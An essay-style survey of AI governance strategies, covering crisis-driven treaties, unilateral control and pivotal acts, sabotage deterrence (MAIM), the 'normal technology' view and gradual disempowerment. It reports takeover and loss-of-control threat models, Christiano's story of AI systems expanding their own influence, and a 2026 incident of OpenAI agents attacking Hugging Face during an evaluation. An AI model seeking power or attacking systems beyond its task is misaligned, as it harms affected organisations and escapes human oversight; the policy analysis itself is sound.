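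COVID-19 had the scale and urgency that, on this view, multilateral control requires. The official death toll is more than 7 million, and estimates of excess deaths run from 19.2 million to 36.3 million. But governments acted separately, competed for vaccines and blamed each other. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the failure to the dispute over the virus's origin, the politicisation of scientific expertise and the weakness of the World Health Organization (WHO). They say AI governance today also suffers from weak institutions and a lack of shared facts. The response to an AI crisis now might therefore be more like the response to COVID-19 than the response to the 2008 financial crisis.

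The pandemic eventually led to an agreement that WHO describes as legally binding. The World Health Assembly adopted it on 20 May 2025, more than five years after WHO declared an emergency. But states had put off the hardest part, an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines and treatments that companies develop from them. The agreement can't open for signature without this annex, according to Hindustan Times' *WHO's pandemic pact paralysed over pathogen sharing*. Developed countries want rapid access to samples and genetic data, while developing countries want enforceable contracts that guarantee them a share of the resulting products.

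The negotiators missed their May 2026 Assembly deadline. Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026), written for the advocacy group Third World Network, reports that some delegations saw no reason to rush after another round in September. A ninth round ended on 13 November without a finished text, though states said they had made significant progress. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) lists three more rounds, in January, February and March. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives the new target as the May 2027 Assembly. That would be more than seven years after the emergency began, and governments would still have to ratify the agreement.

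### Which crises count

Choosing famous crises as examples makes it easy to exaggerate what crises achieve. Nuclear accidents allow a fairer comparison because several well-known ones have happened under the same international agency.

| Crisis | Main international result | Time from the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | No treaty; voluntary safety reviews | About 3 years |
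| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Two binding conventions | 5 months |
| Financial crisis, from the collapse of Lehman Brothers, September 2008 | Financial Stability Board, then Basel III | 7 months, then 27 months |
| Fukushima, March 2011 | Non-binding action plan | 6 months |
| WannaCry, May 2017 | Support for existing norms | No new agreement |
| COVID-19, emergency declared January 2020 | Binding agreement, not yet open for signature | 64 months to adoption |

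Three Mile Island, a partial meltdown in Pennsylvania, released little radiation and mainly changed American regulation. Fukushima received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, yet no comparable treaty followed. The IAEA existed each time, so an experienced institution isn't enough to produce a treaty. Chernobyl differed because its fallout crossed many borders, its source was beyond dispute, and countries had no duty to warn their neighbours, an obvious gap that a short treaty could fill.

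The three cases that Wilkinson and colleagues study in detail all begin with a crisis, so they can't show that control comes *only* after one. Showing that would also require looking for rules that states agreed without a disaster, and there are some, including the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Wilkinson and colleagues would presumably answer that AI is already far more valuable to the leading powers than Antarctica was. This is a reasonable argument, but it is based on the value of AI rather than the history of crises.

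Crises can also lead to unilateral control. Wilkinson and colleagues count the attacks of 11 September 2001 as a source of international cooperation, especially on financial monitoring. But the attacks also made American leaders more willing to act alone against dangerous weapons. In 2003, without explicit Security Council approval, the United States led an invasion of Iraq over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. After an AI disaster, a leading state might likewise decide that it needed to control everyone else's AI and had no time to negotiate.

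### Preparing before the window opens

Because crises mostly speed up mechanisms that already exist, Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to build mechanisms now. They don't want a crisis, and they call their strategy "explicitly second-best".

Wilkinson and colleagues propose preparing draft treaties in advance, so that governments have them ready to use. In 2016 states agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerants, relatively quickly because a full American-led draft had existed for years. An AI draft would have a fixed core and separate modules for different kinds of crisis, and existing bodies would do as much of the enforcement as possible. MIRI's draft treaty could be a starting point, but Wilkinson and colleagues want states to settle the main obligations in advance, which outside researchers can't do for them.

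They would leave the hardest questions, such as enforcement and who pays, until governments are ready to approve the text. This is risky, because the negotiators of the pandemic agreement also left the hardest question until later, and by then most of the pressure to agree had gone. Deferring these questions helps only if states settle them while that pressure lasts.

The paper also recommends triggers, which are predefined conditions that automatically activate emergency powers. A government could then demand data from AI companies or temporarily restrict their systems, subject to court review and public scrutiny. States would agree on "red lines" and carry out a prepared response if one were crossed. Back-channels would let officials talk privately during a crisis, much like the hotline Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis. Government AI safety institutes would supply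 technical teams that could work across borders, and developers would build ways to shut their systems down.

In *Radical Optionality*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, Winter and Bullock (2026) also want to prepare early, but they don't assume that a disaster must come first. They argue that democratic governments should avoid heavy regulation for now while spending almost without limit on the ability to regulate well later. It takes years to hire experts, set up secure ways to share information and design legal powers, so governments that start only when the danger is unmistakable will probably be too late for a proportionate response.

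Their proposals include mandatory reports from AI companies, protection for whistleblowers, government testing of models, better security against theft and a reserve corps of private experts for emergencies. They also favor "if-then" rules, which take effect only when a specified condition is met. They accept that much of the money may be wasted, because they think even a 5% chance of making a change as large as the industrial revolution go better would justify the cost.

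They also cite California's SB 1047 to show how quickly a ready-made rule can go out of date. The 2024 bill, which the governor vetoed, applied to models that cost over $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after reportedly spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. An agency could have updated the threshold much faster than a legislature. A dormant treaty would have the same problem if its numbers went five years without an update.

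Winter and Bullock disagree with the Chatham House paper about emergency powers. They leave these powers off their list because a government could use them to entrench itself or punish a company it disliked. They also focus on national governments, with information-sharing among allies. This kind of capacity would help a government join a treaty, but it would also help one that preferred to act alone.

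### If the wake-up call fails

Anton Leicht, in *Against Wake-Up Calls*, warns AI policy advocates against counting on a shock to make their proposals popular. A shock can alert people to a danger and still lead them to prepare the wrong defence. Leicht compares the advocates to the French planners who responded to German rearmament by fortifying the border against another First World War. In 1940 the German army went around the fortifications.

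He gives several reasons to expect trouble. Safeguards may stop minor criminals from using AI to cause visible but limited harm, so the first serious misuse could come from a determined group and be enormous. Near-misses rarely make headlines. Job losses may be too gradual to cause a shock until very many people have lost out. People may also not recognise AI's part in a disaster in time, because an AI-assisted cyberattack can look like the work of a talented hacker and an investigation into a pandemic can take years. Wilkinson and colleagues want joint investigations for this reason, but even a faster investigation might lag behind news coverage. AI's part is easier to recognise when AI agents carry out the attack themselves, as OpenAI's did against Hugging Face in July 2026.

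Leicht also thinks that the first shock matters more than later ones, because that is when politicians choose their positions. If the first shock is a market panic caused by a deepfake, they may focus on fake videos and take less interest in a later crisis over control of AI systems. He recommends getting better at tracing harms back to AI and building alliances with groups, such as unions, that could suddenly become influential. He mostly discusses national politics, but an international agreement would have to withstand the same confusion in several countries at once.

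The whole strategy also needs the first big crisis to be survivable. Suppose that each serious AI crisis has a probability $r$ of leading to effective control and a probability $q$ of being unrecoverable, and that otherwise life goes on until the next one. If these chances stay the same, the probability $P$ that control comes before an unrecoverable crisis satisfies

$$P = r + (1-r-q)P, \qquad \text{so} \qquad P=\frac{r}{r+q}.$$

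With $r = 0.2$ and $q = 0.05$, $P$ is 80%, which leaves a one in five chance that an unrecoverable crisis comes before control does, even though only one crisis in twenty is unrecoverable. If preparation doubled $r$ to 0.4, that chance would fall to about 11%. These numbers are illustrative, and Leicht's arguments suggest that the real ones could get worse over time. Safeguards that prevent smaller crises would raise $q$ for those that remain, and a badly handled first crisis would lower $r$ for the next.

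## The case for control by one leading state, and the threat of sabotage by its rivals

Shared control requires governments to agree, whether gradually or after a disaster. If they won't agree, or can't trust the agreement, some country or company will still be the first to build the most capable AI. People who favour unilateral control conclude that a responsible actor should build it first and set the terms for everyone else.

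The case for control by one state depends on the size of its lead. A country two years ahead can spend a year making its systems safe and still finish first, but a country two months ahead can't. A treaty that binds only honest countries would shorten an honest leader's lead or give the lead to a country that cheated. A country with a secure lead could also offer its rivals a deal later, when they could no longer hope to win. Multilateral proposals start with an agreement, whereas this approach delays it until the leader can dictate most of the terms.

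### Singletons and decisive leads

Such a race could end in what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and has effective control over the major features of its domain.

A singleton could be a conquering state, but it could also be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a dominant AI or a set of self-enforcing global norms. States could therefore create one by treaty, while an actor with a decisive strategic advantage could create one without anyone else's consent. A singleton could end arms races and other problems that arise because nobody can make countries cooperate, but nobody would be left to correct its mistakes.

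Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for government-led development in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that the US government would take charge of superintelligence by about 2027 or 2028. He thought private companies might still do much of the work, as defence contractors do, but that start-ups couldn't protect the secrets from China and shouldn't command such a powerful weapon. He expected automated researchers to make about a decade of progress in algorithms in a year or less, so a small early lead could become very large. The United States and its allies could use part of that lead to work on safety, and then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for limits on dangerous projects.

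Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposes an "entente", in which a coalition of democracies takes the lead in AI. The coalition would secure its supply chain, scale up quickly and delay its adversaries' access to chips. It would use AI to gain military superiority while offering the technology's benefits to a growing number of countries in return for their support. Eventually even its rivals would do better to accept the offer than to compete. The members would have to agree among themselves, but for everyone outside the coalition this would be unilateral control.

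By 2026 Amodei was putting more emphasis on what democracies might do with such power. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he doubts whether existing political systems are mature enough to handle it. According to The Decoder, his central demand is that democracies use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries. Current Affairs, a left-wing magazine, objects that he still divides the world into good democracies and bad autocracies. Outsiders have less reason to trust a coalition's promise of restraint if its members can redefine restraint whenever they like.

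Tegmark's *The AGI Entente Delusion* argues on different grounds that the plan harms American security, whatever one's politics, because winning the race doesn't give a country control of a superintelligence if nobody knows how to control one. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, in a paper that the Washington Examiner summarises in *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*, argue that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating because it raises the risks of great-power war, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy. Aschenbrenner and Amodei can reply that these risks are worse without a clear leader, but that reply works only if the lead is long enough to use and rivals let the leader keep it.

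### Washington's refusal to be bound

The US government rejects global rules for AI but does not endorse the whole of this argument. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a United Nations meeting in September 2025 that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. He presented national independence, rather than bureaucratic management, as the way to a good future with AI. He rejected global governance again at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

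The administration does want to set terms for others, mainly through the market. According to its 2025 AI Action Plan, the country with the largest AI ecosystem will "set global AI standards and reap broad economic and military ..." (quoted by the consultancy American Global Strategies, 2026). If other countries build on American chips and models, they will have to accept American choices even if they never sign an agreement. Washington would gradually gain considerable control this way without a decisive strategic advantage, but that wouldn't by itself stop a determined rival from building something dangerous.

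### Pivotal acts and pivotal processes

AI safety researchers had a version of this dispute before governments took much interest. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued that the first group able to build a controllable superhuman AI might have only months or a few years before less careful groups could build an uncontrolled one. The first group would therefore need to carry out a *pivotal act*, something drastic enough to stop everyone else from doing so. His usual example was melting all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI, though he meant it to illustrate the scale of action required and did not consider it a workable plan.

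A pivotal act would impose control about as suddenly as possible. The group would have a strong reason to prepare in secret, because anyone who learned of the plan would try to stop it. The group would also have to trust its judgment that its AI was safe, which makes this an extreme case of the unilateralist's curse. Yudkowsky later called for an international halt instead, as MIRI does now.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, objected in two 2022 essays. He argued that a laboratory planning to shut down all the others would alarm them and their governments, which would then share less and race harder. Its own staff might also fight over who got to use the system. Critch preferred a *pivotal process*, in which many companies, governments and other institutions together move the world onto a safer path. For example, a laboratory could demonstrate a danger and leave it to governments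 to regulate hardware.

Critch's process could still be fast, as the response to Chernobyl was, but outsiders would see it coming because many of them would take part. Yudkowsky worried that such a process would be too slow or too weak when a single holdout could end the world. So they disagreed partly about timing. If the second dangerous system comes a few months after the first, there is little time for Critch's process, and it has to start well before the first system appears.

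### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Both a national project and a pivotal act assume that rivals will let the leader finish. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, think they won't. Their paper *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes MAIM on the following grounds:

- A state that alone possessed superintelligence could dominate the others, perhaps by developing weapons that defeat nuclear deterrence. If it lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger anyway.
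- Rivals understand this, or soon will, and can't rely on promises that the leader will behave well.
- They can sabotage the leader's project before it succeeds.
- A state that expects sabotage has much less reason to make a bid for dominance.

States begin by spying on each other's projects and can escalate to covert interference with training, then to open cyberattacks and finally to physical attacks on data centres or the power supply. The earlier steps give the other side warning and time to negotiate. To keep the fighting limited, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to discuss the steps in advance, verify how each other's data centres are being used and build those data centres away from cities.

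*Superintelligence Strategy* calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) the default because no state needs a treaty to begin sabotaging its rivals' AI projects. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) note that intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology and that military cyber units already prepare attacks on it. Advanced AI is also vulnerable because it needs enormous, hot and expensive data centres, and chips from a fragile supply chain. *Superintelligence Strategy* says MAIM describes what rivals are able and motivated to do, and denies advocating attacks.

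This shows that states have the means for sabotage and may soon have the motive, but it doesn't show that deterrence already works. If fear of sabotage were holding the leading states back, we would expect them to hesitate. But Mazarr observes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that investment continues at breakneck pace in both the United States and China, and that neither government seems to expect a sudden strategic defeat. MAIM is better described as a forecast of what will happen once governments take superintelligence seriously.

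The comparison with nuclear deterrence can also mislead. Under Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), each side could retaliate after a nuclear attack, so neither dared to attack first. MAIM relies on attacking before a rival finishes its AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference and compare MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. Mazarr, a political scientist at the research institute RAND, thinks MAIM reverses the logic of MAD, because the Cold War superpowers avoided direct war when a first strike was useless.

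### Seeing a rival's progress

A state can't time an attack well unless it knows how far its rival has got. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives four reasons why a state might not know this.

Data centres and chips are visible, but they are an unreliable guide to progress because better algorithms can matter as much. DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025 surprised senior American officials, even though they had been watching China's AI industry for years. Spies would have to monitor many laboratories and sites, and progress may come in bursts, too quickly for them to notice and for leaders to respond. The spying could also raise tensions, since a spy who can measure a rival's progress can probably steal the results too.

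Arnold worries that American analysts could err in either direction. They might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud computing programme and recommend sabotage, or they might miss a new model architecture and do nothing until it was too late. A frightened government could attack on weak evidence, and its rival, expecting this, could attack even earlier.

A small example shows how easily this could happen. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the rival is close to a decisive breakthrough. Analysts raise the alarm 90% of the time if it is, and 10% of the time if it isn't. When they raise the alarm, the chance that they are right is

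$$\frac{0.05\times0.9}{0.05\times0.9+0.95\times0.1}\approx 32\%.$$

About two alarms in three are false. Now let $D$ be the harm of being dominated, $C$ the cost of attacking, including any war that follows, and $s$ the chance that the attack prevents the breakthrough. A government that simply compares expected harms will attack when the probability $p$ of a breakthrough satisfies

$$p > \frac{C}{sD}.$$

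If being dominated by a rival would be four times as bad for a government as attacking, and the attack is sure to work, the government attacks once it sees more than a 25% chance of being dominated. It can therefore attack after an alarm that is probably false.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that bad information is a danger in any race to superintelligence, because rivals would spy and make mistakes even without MAIM. Agreed inspections, they say, would help rivals make fewer mistakes. They add that in most projections, automated research would take months or years, not days, to reach superintelligence, which leaves time to respond.

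They're right that the problem exists without MAIM. But a government that has told its forces to prepare sabotage, and its rivals to expect it, may act on a false alarm that it would otherwise have ignored. Inspections would reduce this danger, but the states that most need them would probably be the least willing to let inspectors in. Barnett and Scher are somewhat more hopeful, since states could increase both visibility and their ability to sabotage each other until the arrangement was stable.

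### Where to draw the line

Even with perfect information, a government wouldn't know when to act. The RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr argued in an earlier essay that AI development has no obvious threshold at which an attack becomes justified. Mazarr restates this objection and quotes their fear of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side studies the other with near-paranoid attention. The leading state could also advance in small steps, none of which seemed worth a war.

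Hendrycks and Khoja propose a threshold for sabotage, which they call an *intelligence recursion*, where AI systems do AI research with full autonomy instead of helping human researchers. They think sabotage would clearly be warranted if a rival had a huge fleet of AIs engineering the next generation by themselves. David Abecassis, a co-author of the MIRI treaty, objects that such a process might take only days or weeks, so a state that waited for it to begin would act too late. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that inspections would in that case let states agree on an earlier threshold with more room for error.

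They also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise thresholds. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Governments can clarify their positions through talks or, if talks fail, through a minor act of sabotage.

The cyberattack example is only partly reassuring. An attack on a power grid is a single event that everybody recognises, whereas AI research becomes more automated gradually. If a company's systems do a quarter of its research, then half, then nearly all of it, there may never be a day when a rival can confidently say that recursion has begun. Vague lines can deter a cautious state from getting close, but they also make it easier for two governments to disagree about whether somebody has crossed one.

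### Whether sabotage would work

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that an attack would stop a determined country for long. The country could rebuild its data centres, move the work elsewhere, spread training across many sites or put the hardware underground. The attacker would also risk retaliation. The 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and a missile strike on an American data centre would be far more provocative. China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war.

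The RAND researchers add that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. They also see little reason for a threatened state to halt its project, since it would lose roughly as much by halting as it would from sabotage.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful without being decisive. Large data centres are hard to bury because they give off so much heat, a blockade of the chip supply could last months or years, and protecting everything would take time and money that a country in a race wants to spend on research. Paying for that protection anyway would reveal the country's intentions. Deterrence may also push a project away from the riskiest methods without stopping it. The RAND comparison isn't quite right either, because a country that halts voluntarily keeps its data centres and avoids a war.

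Doubts about whether sabotage would work make some of the earlier fears less serious. In the example above, if an attack worked only half the time, the threshold for attacking would rise from 25% to 50%, and an alarm with a 32% chance of being right would no longer justify an attack. But the leader can make the same calculation, so the doubts that make a rival less likely to attack by mistake also weaken its ability to deter a real bid for dominance.

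In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks the argument into three claims and gives each a probability. For simplicity, he makes the United States the leader and China the saboteur, although he thinks Russia may have even more reason to attack because it can't otherwise compete.

| Claim | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | About 70% |
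| If so, it delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage | About 60% |
| If it does, the United States backs down to avoid a world war | About 60% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25%, which is too low to count on but much too high to ignore. The figures are one researcher's judgment, but they show how an outcome can be unlikely even when each claim it depends on is fairly likely. They also depend on how quickly AI improves, and MAIM works best at a moderate pace. If AI improves too quickly, China may notice too late, and if it improves too slowly, the United States may never get far enough ahead for China to risk a war.

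Delaney treats the question of whether MAIM would be desirable separately. His comparison can be written with $w$ for the chance that sabotage leads to nuclear war, $a_M$ and $a_R$ for the chances of solving alignment with the delay and without it, and $V_S$ and $V_U$ for the values of a future shared with China and one dominated by the United States. If both nuclear war and failed alignment count as zero, MAIM is better when

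$$(1-w)\,a_M V_S > a_R V_U.$$

Suppose the two futures are equally good and the chance of war is 20%. A delay that raises the chance of solving alignment from 40% to 60% is worth the risk, but one that raises it to 45% isn't. Accepting a high risk of conflict can therefore be reasonable for someone who thinks alignment is nearly hopeless without more time, but not for someone who thinks it's fairly easy.

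### Reassuring rivals

A leading state could try to avoid attack by convincing its rivals that they have nothing to fear. Hendrycks and Khoja think this is hopeless, since Russia would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines the problem in more detail and reaches a less pessimistic conclusion.

They use *trampling* to mean using a decisive strategic advantage to threaten another country's survival, and *restraint* to mean a decision not to trample even when it would be easy. Making that decision believable beforehand is difficult. International relations scholars have studied how states make commitments credible by accepting costs, but superintelligence creates two special problems. The leader might become so powerful that today's costs would no longer matter to it. Its intentions might also change,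 because new people take office or because the same people find they enjoy dominance.

Merely spending money on reassurance doesn't help much, because an aggressive leader has even more to gain than a peaceful one from avoiding an early attack. It would pay the same amount and dominate its rivals later. A penalty for breaking the promise is better in principle, but it has to exceed everything the leader could gain by breaking it. Reputational damage is unlikely to be enough, because American voters might not punish a president for deceiving China, and other countries might no longer be able to punish the United States. Patell and Guest see more promise in placing assets in escrow, so that the United States would recover them only if it kept its word. They concede that this has little precedent and that the assets might have to be enormous.

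The leader could instead try to make itself unable to violate other countries' sovereignty. It could build AI systems that lacked the capabilities needed to do so, or that refused to help even when the government ordered them to. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their systems should behave. But developers can't yet make AI refuse reliably. A system that looks harmless might also help invent an ordinary weapon or design a successor without the safeguard. Permanently locking a rule into every later system would itself be dangerous, because someone could lock in a bad rule the same way.

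The United States may not need to reassure its rivals completely. A rival might doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that the United States would use one for conquest. It might also expect to catch up eventually, so the promise would only have to hold until then. In the earlier example, a rival that saw only a 50% chance of being trampled after an American breakthrough would put the danger at about 16% instead of 32%. That is below the 25% at which it would attack. Several weak measures together, including regular diplomacy, could therefore prevent a war that no single promise would prevent.

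RAND researchers also propose making countries harder to overrun. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each keeps up in AI and strengthens its defences. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise proposes that the United States protect its AI industry and prepare for rivals' AI-enabled weapons without trying to win or slow an AI race. These measures would make it less dangerous to be second in AI, but would do much less to protect against an AI system that escaped everyone's control.

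### Why a leader would hide its progress

The measures that protect a leader from sabotage also make its project harder for others to see. Delaney lists policies for people who prefer MAIM, such as building data centres in remote places and stopping short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can spy on the project and interfere with it. For people who prefer an American race, he lists policies such as hardening data centres and spreading out training. Wildeford and Delaney describe a leader that would also obscure how advanced its AI was, so that an enemy couldn't judge when or where to strike.

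Mazarr's proposal contains a similar conflict. He wants the United States to hide and disperse parts of its AI infrastructure while learning as much as possible about China's. If China did the same, each country's concealment would defeat the other's intelligence gathering.

Spies might discover that a project was close to superintelligence, but they would normally tell only their own government. Two years of steady improvement could then look like one sudden change to other outsiders, including the public, most smaller countries and even the leader's allies.

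Secrecy could also provoke the attack it was meant to prevent, because a rival that can't see what the leader has built may assume the worst. Patell and Guest note that, to be reassured, a rival would need to know that the AI systems it can see won't help to trample it and that there are no powerful systems it can't see. Confirming that there are no hidden systems could require outsiders to track large amounts of computing power across the United States. An American government that wanted rivals to believe in its restraint would therefore have to accept much of the inspection it had hoped to avoid by acting alone.

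## The case that there is no single moment of control

Two camps expect AI to change the world through many separate choices that companies, governments and ordinary users will make over years. The first thinks existing institutions can probably cope, while the second thinks people could lose control of their societies without anybody seizing it. Both disagree with leaders racing to superintelligence, rivals planning sabotage and negotiators waiting for a crisis, who all expect a few people to make a few decisive choices about AI.

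### Why adoption sets the pace

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the more optimistic case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they still expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades.

*AI as Normal Technology* separates the invention of new methods, the development of applications, and adoption, when people and organisations change how they work. Narayanan illustrates these stages with programming in slides of the same title. Language models are the method, an AI code editor is the application, and individuals who use AI to make simple apps are early adopters. Methods can improve suddenly, but most of the economic effects come only in the later stages.

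Applications take a long time to develop where mistakes can do serious harm. The game-playing system AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through similar practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because the practice had to be safe. Even careful testing can mislead developers. A tool from the health software company Epic seemed to predict sepsis accurately in testing, but it missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had relied on diagnoses doctors had already made.

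Adoption can take even longer. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers.

This argument doesn't depend on AI capabilities growing slowly, so their fast growth since 2025 doesn't refute it. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that capable systems will automatically gain power, because organisations normally require a system to perform well on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of supervising AI.

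But Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI, which is a large exception for anyone worried about a decisive strategic advantage. A government that wants to disable a rival's defences doesn't need the rest of the economy to reorganise first.

### Resilience instead of non-proliferation

If most benefits and harms come from how people use AI, restricting who can build it is an indirect way to prevent harm. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose most *non-proliferation* measures, such as licences to build powerful models and bans on releasing their weights. They argue that the necessary knowledge is already widespread and that training keeps getting cheaper. If only a few companies supply everybody, one flaw can also affect everybody, as when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

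They prefer *resilience*, meaning a society's ability to limit harm and recover from it. A model can't distinguish a marketer from a fraudster when either asks for a persuasive email, but email filters and secure browsers can still stop the fraud. Likewise, companies that make synthetic DNA can screen suspicious orders whether or not the customer used AI.

National regulators would impose many of the remaining controls, one industry at a time. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power plants, partly because a country suffers most from its own accidents. They expect careless use of AI to do most of its damage at home too, which gives each government a reason to act without a treaty. Safety can also help companies compete. The self-driving car company Cruise fell behind its more cautious rival Waymo partly because Cruise lost its licence.

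The AI Futures Project doubts that companies are so cautious. Its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, describes an untested update that led Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to call itself "MechaHitler" and post violent abuse for hours. X shut Grok down briefly and then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions. This is good evidence that a company can release AI carelessly to a huge audience, but weaker evidence about hospitals or power stations, where regulators and liability give managers more reason to hesitate.

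Misuse is a bigger problem for the argument, because criminals don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Kapoor and Narayanan concede this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). The paper is a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their account of the labour market but thinks AI's dangers justify unusual restrictions. Their case for safety therefore depends on a separate claim, that defenders can benefit from AI at least as much as attackers. Automated tools have found software flaws on a superhuman scale for years. These tools were freely available, but defenders made better use of them because they knew their own systems.

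The essay acknowledges that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended, and that the transition may be rough. Restricting a new model could give defenders only a few extra months, because openly available models soon catch up. Resilience also needs legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, which the US government is bad at providing. Critics could fairly say that relying on resilience is nearly as optimistic as relying on a treaty.

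The events of 2026 also challenge the claim that risks come mainly from deployment. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, before slow adoption could have restrained them. Better defences at Hugging Face might have helped, which supports the case for resilience, but so might tighter rules on how companies test their models.

Kapoor and Narayanan still defend their position, while accepting that AI agents are improving. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, in a newsletter named after the original essay, objected that the prompt ran to many thousands of lines and that Google had released neither the code nor the logs. But they accepted mounting evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no help. Their list of essays,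 *At a glance*, includes later pieces arguing that AI won't replace software engineers and that agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. In October, in the Ezra Klein Show episode *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), Narayanan again defended the view that past technologies are a guide to AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that openly released models may make society more resilient but would make a superintelligence harder to control if one appeared. They therefore recommend pursuing such measures cautiously and being ready to change course. A government following that advice would need to recognise in time that AI was no longer behaving normally, and developers can't take back weights they have already released.

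### Losing control without a takeover

*What failure looks like* (2019), a blog post by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is a well-known early version of the pessimistic view of gradual change. Christiano thought that failure would probably not look like a sudden takeover by a malicious AI. In the first part of his story, machine learning makes people much better at getting what they can measure. A police force, for example, could reduce reported crime without making anyone safer. In the second part, training produces systems that try to expand their own influence, and these eventually cause sudden breakdowns.

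In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) develop the slow part of this story without assuming that AI systems seek power. They argue that modern societies serve people fairly well partly because of voting, strikes and consumer boycotts, but also because economies, cultures and states have always depended on people. If AI ends that dependence, economies, cultures and states could stop serving people even if every AI system does what its owner asked.

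Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and workers' pay has stayed near 60% of it for over a century. Companies produce what people want because people can pay for it, and most people earn that money by working. If AI does the work more cheaply, that income goes elsewhere. People might still get richer through investments or state benefits, but lose influence over what the economy produces.

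A small example shows how growth could hide this. Suppose people direct 90 units of spending and AI systems direct 10. Human-directed spending grows by 3% a year and AI-directed spending by 30%. After $t$ years the human share is

$$s(t)=\frac{90(1.03)^t}{90(1.03)^t+10(1.30)^t}.$$

After ten years people direct 34% more spending than at the start, but their share of all spending has fallen from 90% to 47%. After twenty years they direct 81% more, and their share is 8%. The share falls by less than six percentage points each year. The growth rates are invented, but a society could go through something like this while every annual report showed people getting richer.

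Kulveit and colleagues also describe a worse outcome in which AI businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, until some people can't afford necessities even though the economy is booming.

Ideas have always needed people to spread them, and an ideology that destroyed its followers usually disappeared with them, which limited how harmful ideologies could become. AI systems can now write, recommend and circulate material, and may increasingly do so for each other. An idea could then spread because it suits AI systems, or because AI has tested thousands of versions to find the most addictive one. People would also have less time to learn how to resist it.

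Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even dictators have to keep enough people cooperative. States funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A state funded by taxes on AI companies could become similarly unresponsive. It could also use AI for policing and surveillance, and an AI system might obey an order to fire on a crowd that a soldier might refuse. Elections could continue, but citizens would have little to bargain with if the government ignored them.

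### How the losses reinforce one another

These systems may not be able to correct one another. A government could tax AI companies and give the money to people who had lost their jobs, but those people would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. If the government also regulated AI-made culture to protect them, it would gain power over what they heard about the government. Meanwhile, companies could spend their growing profits on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

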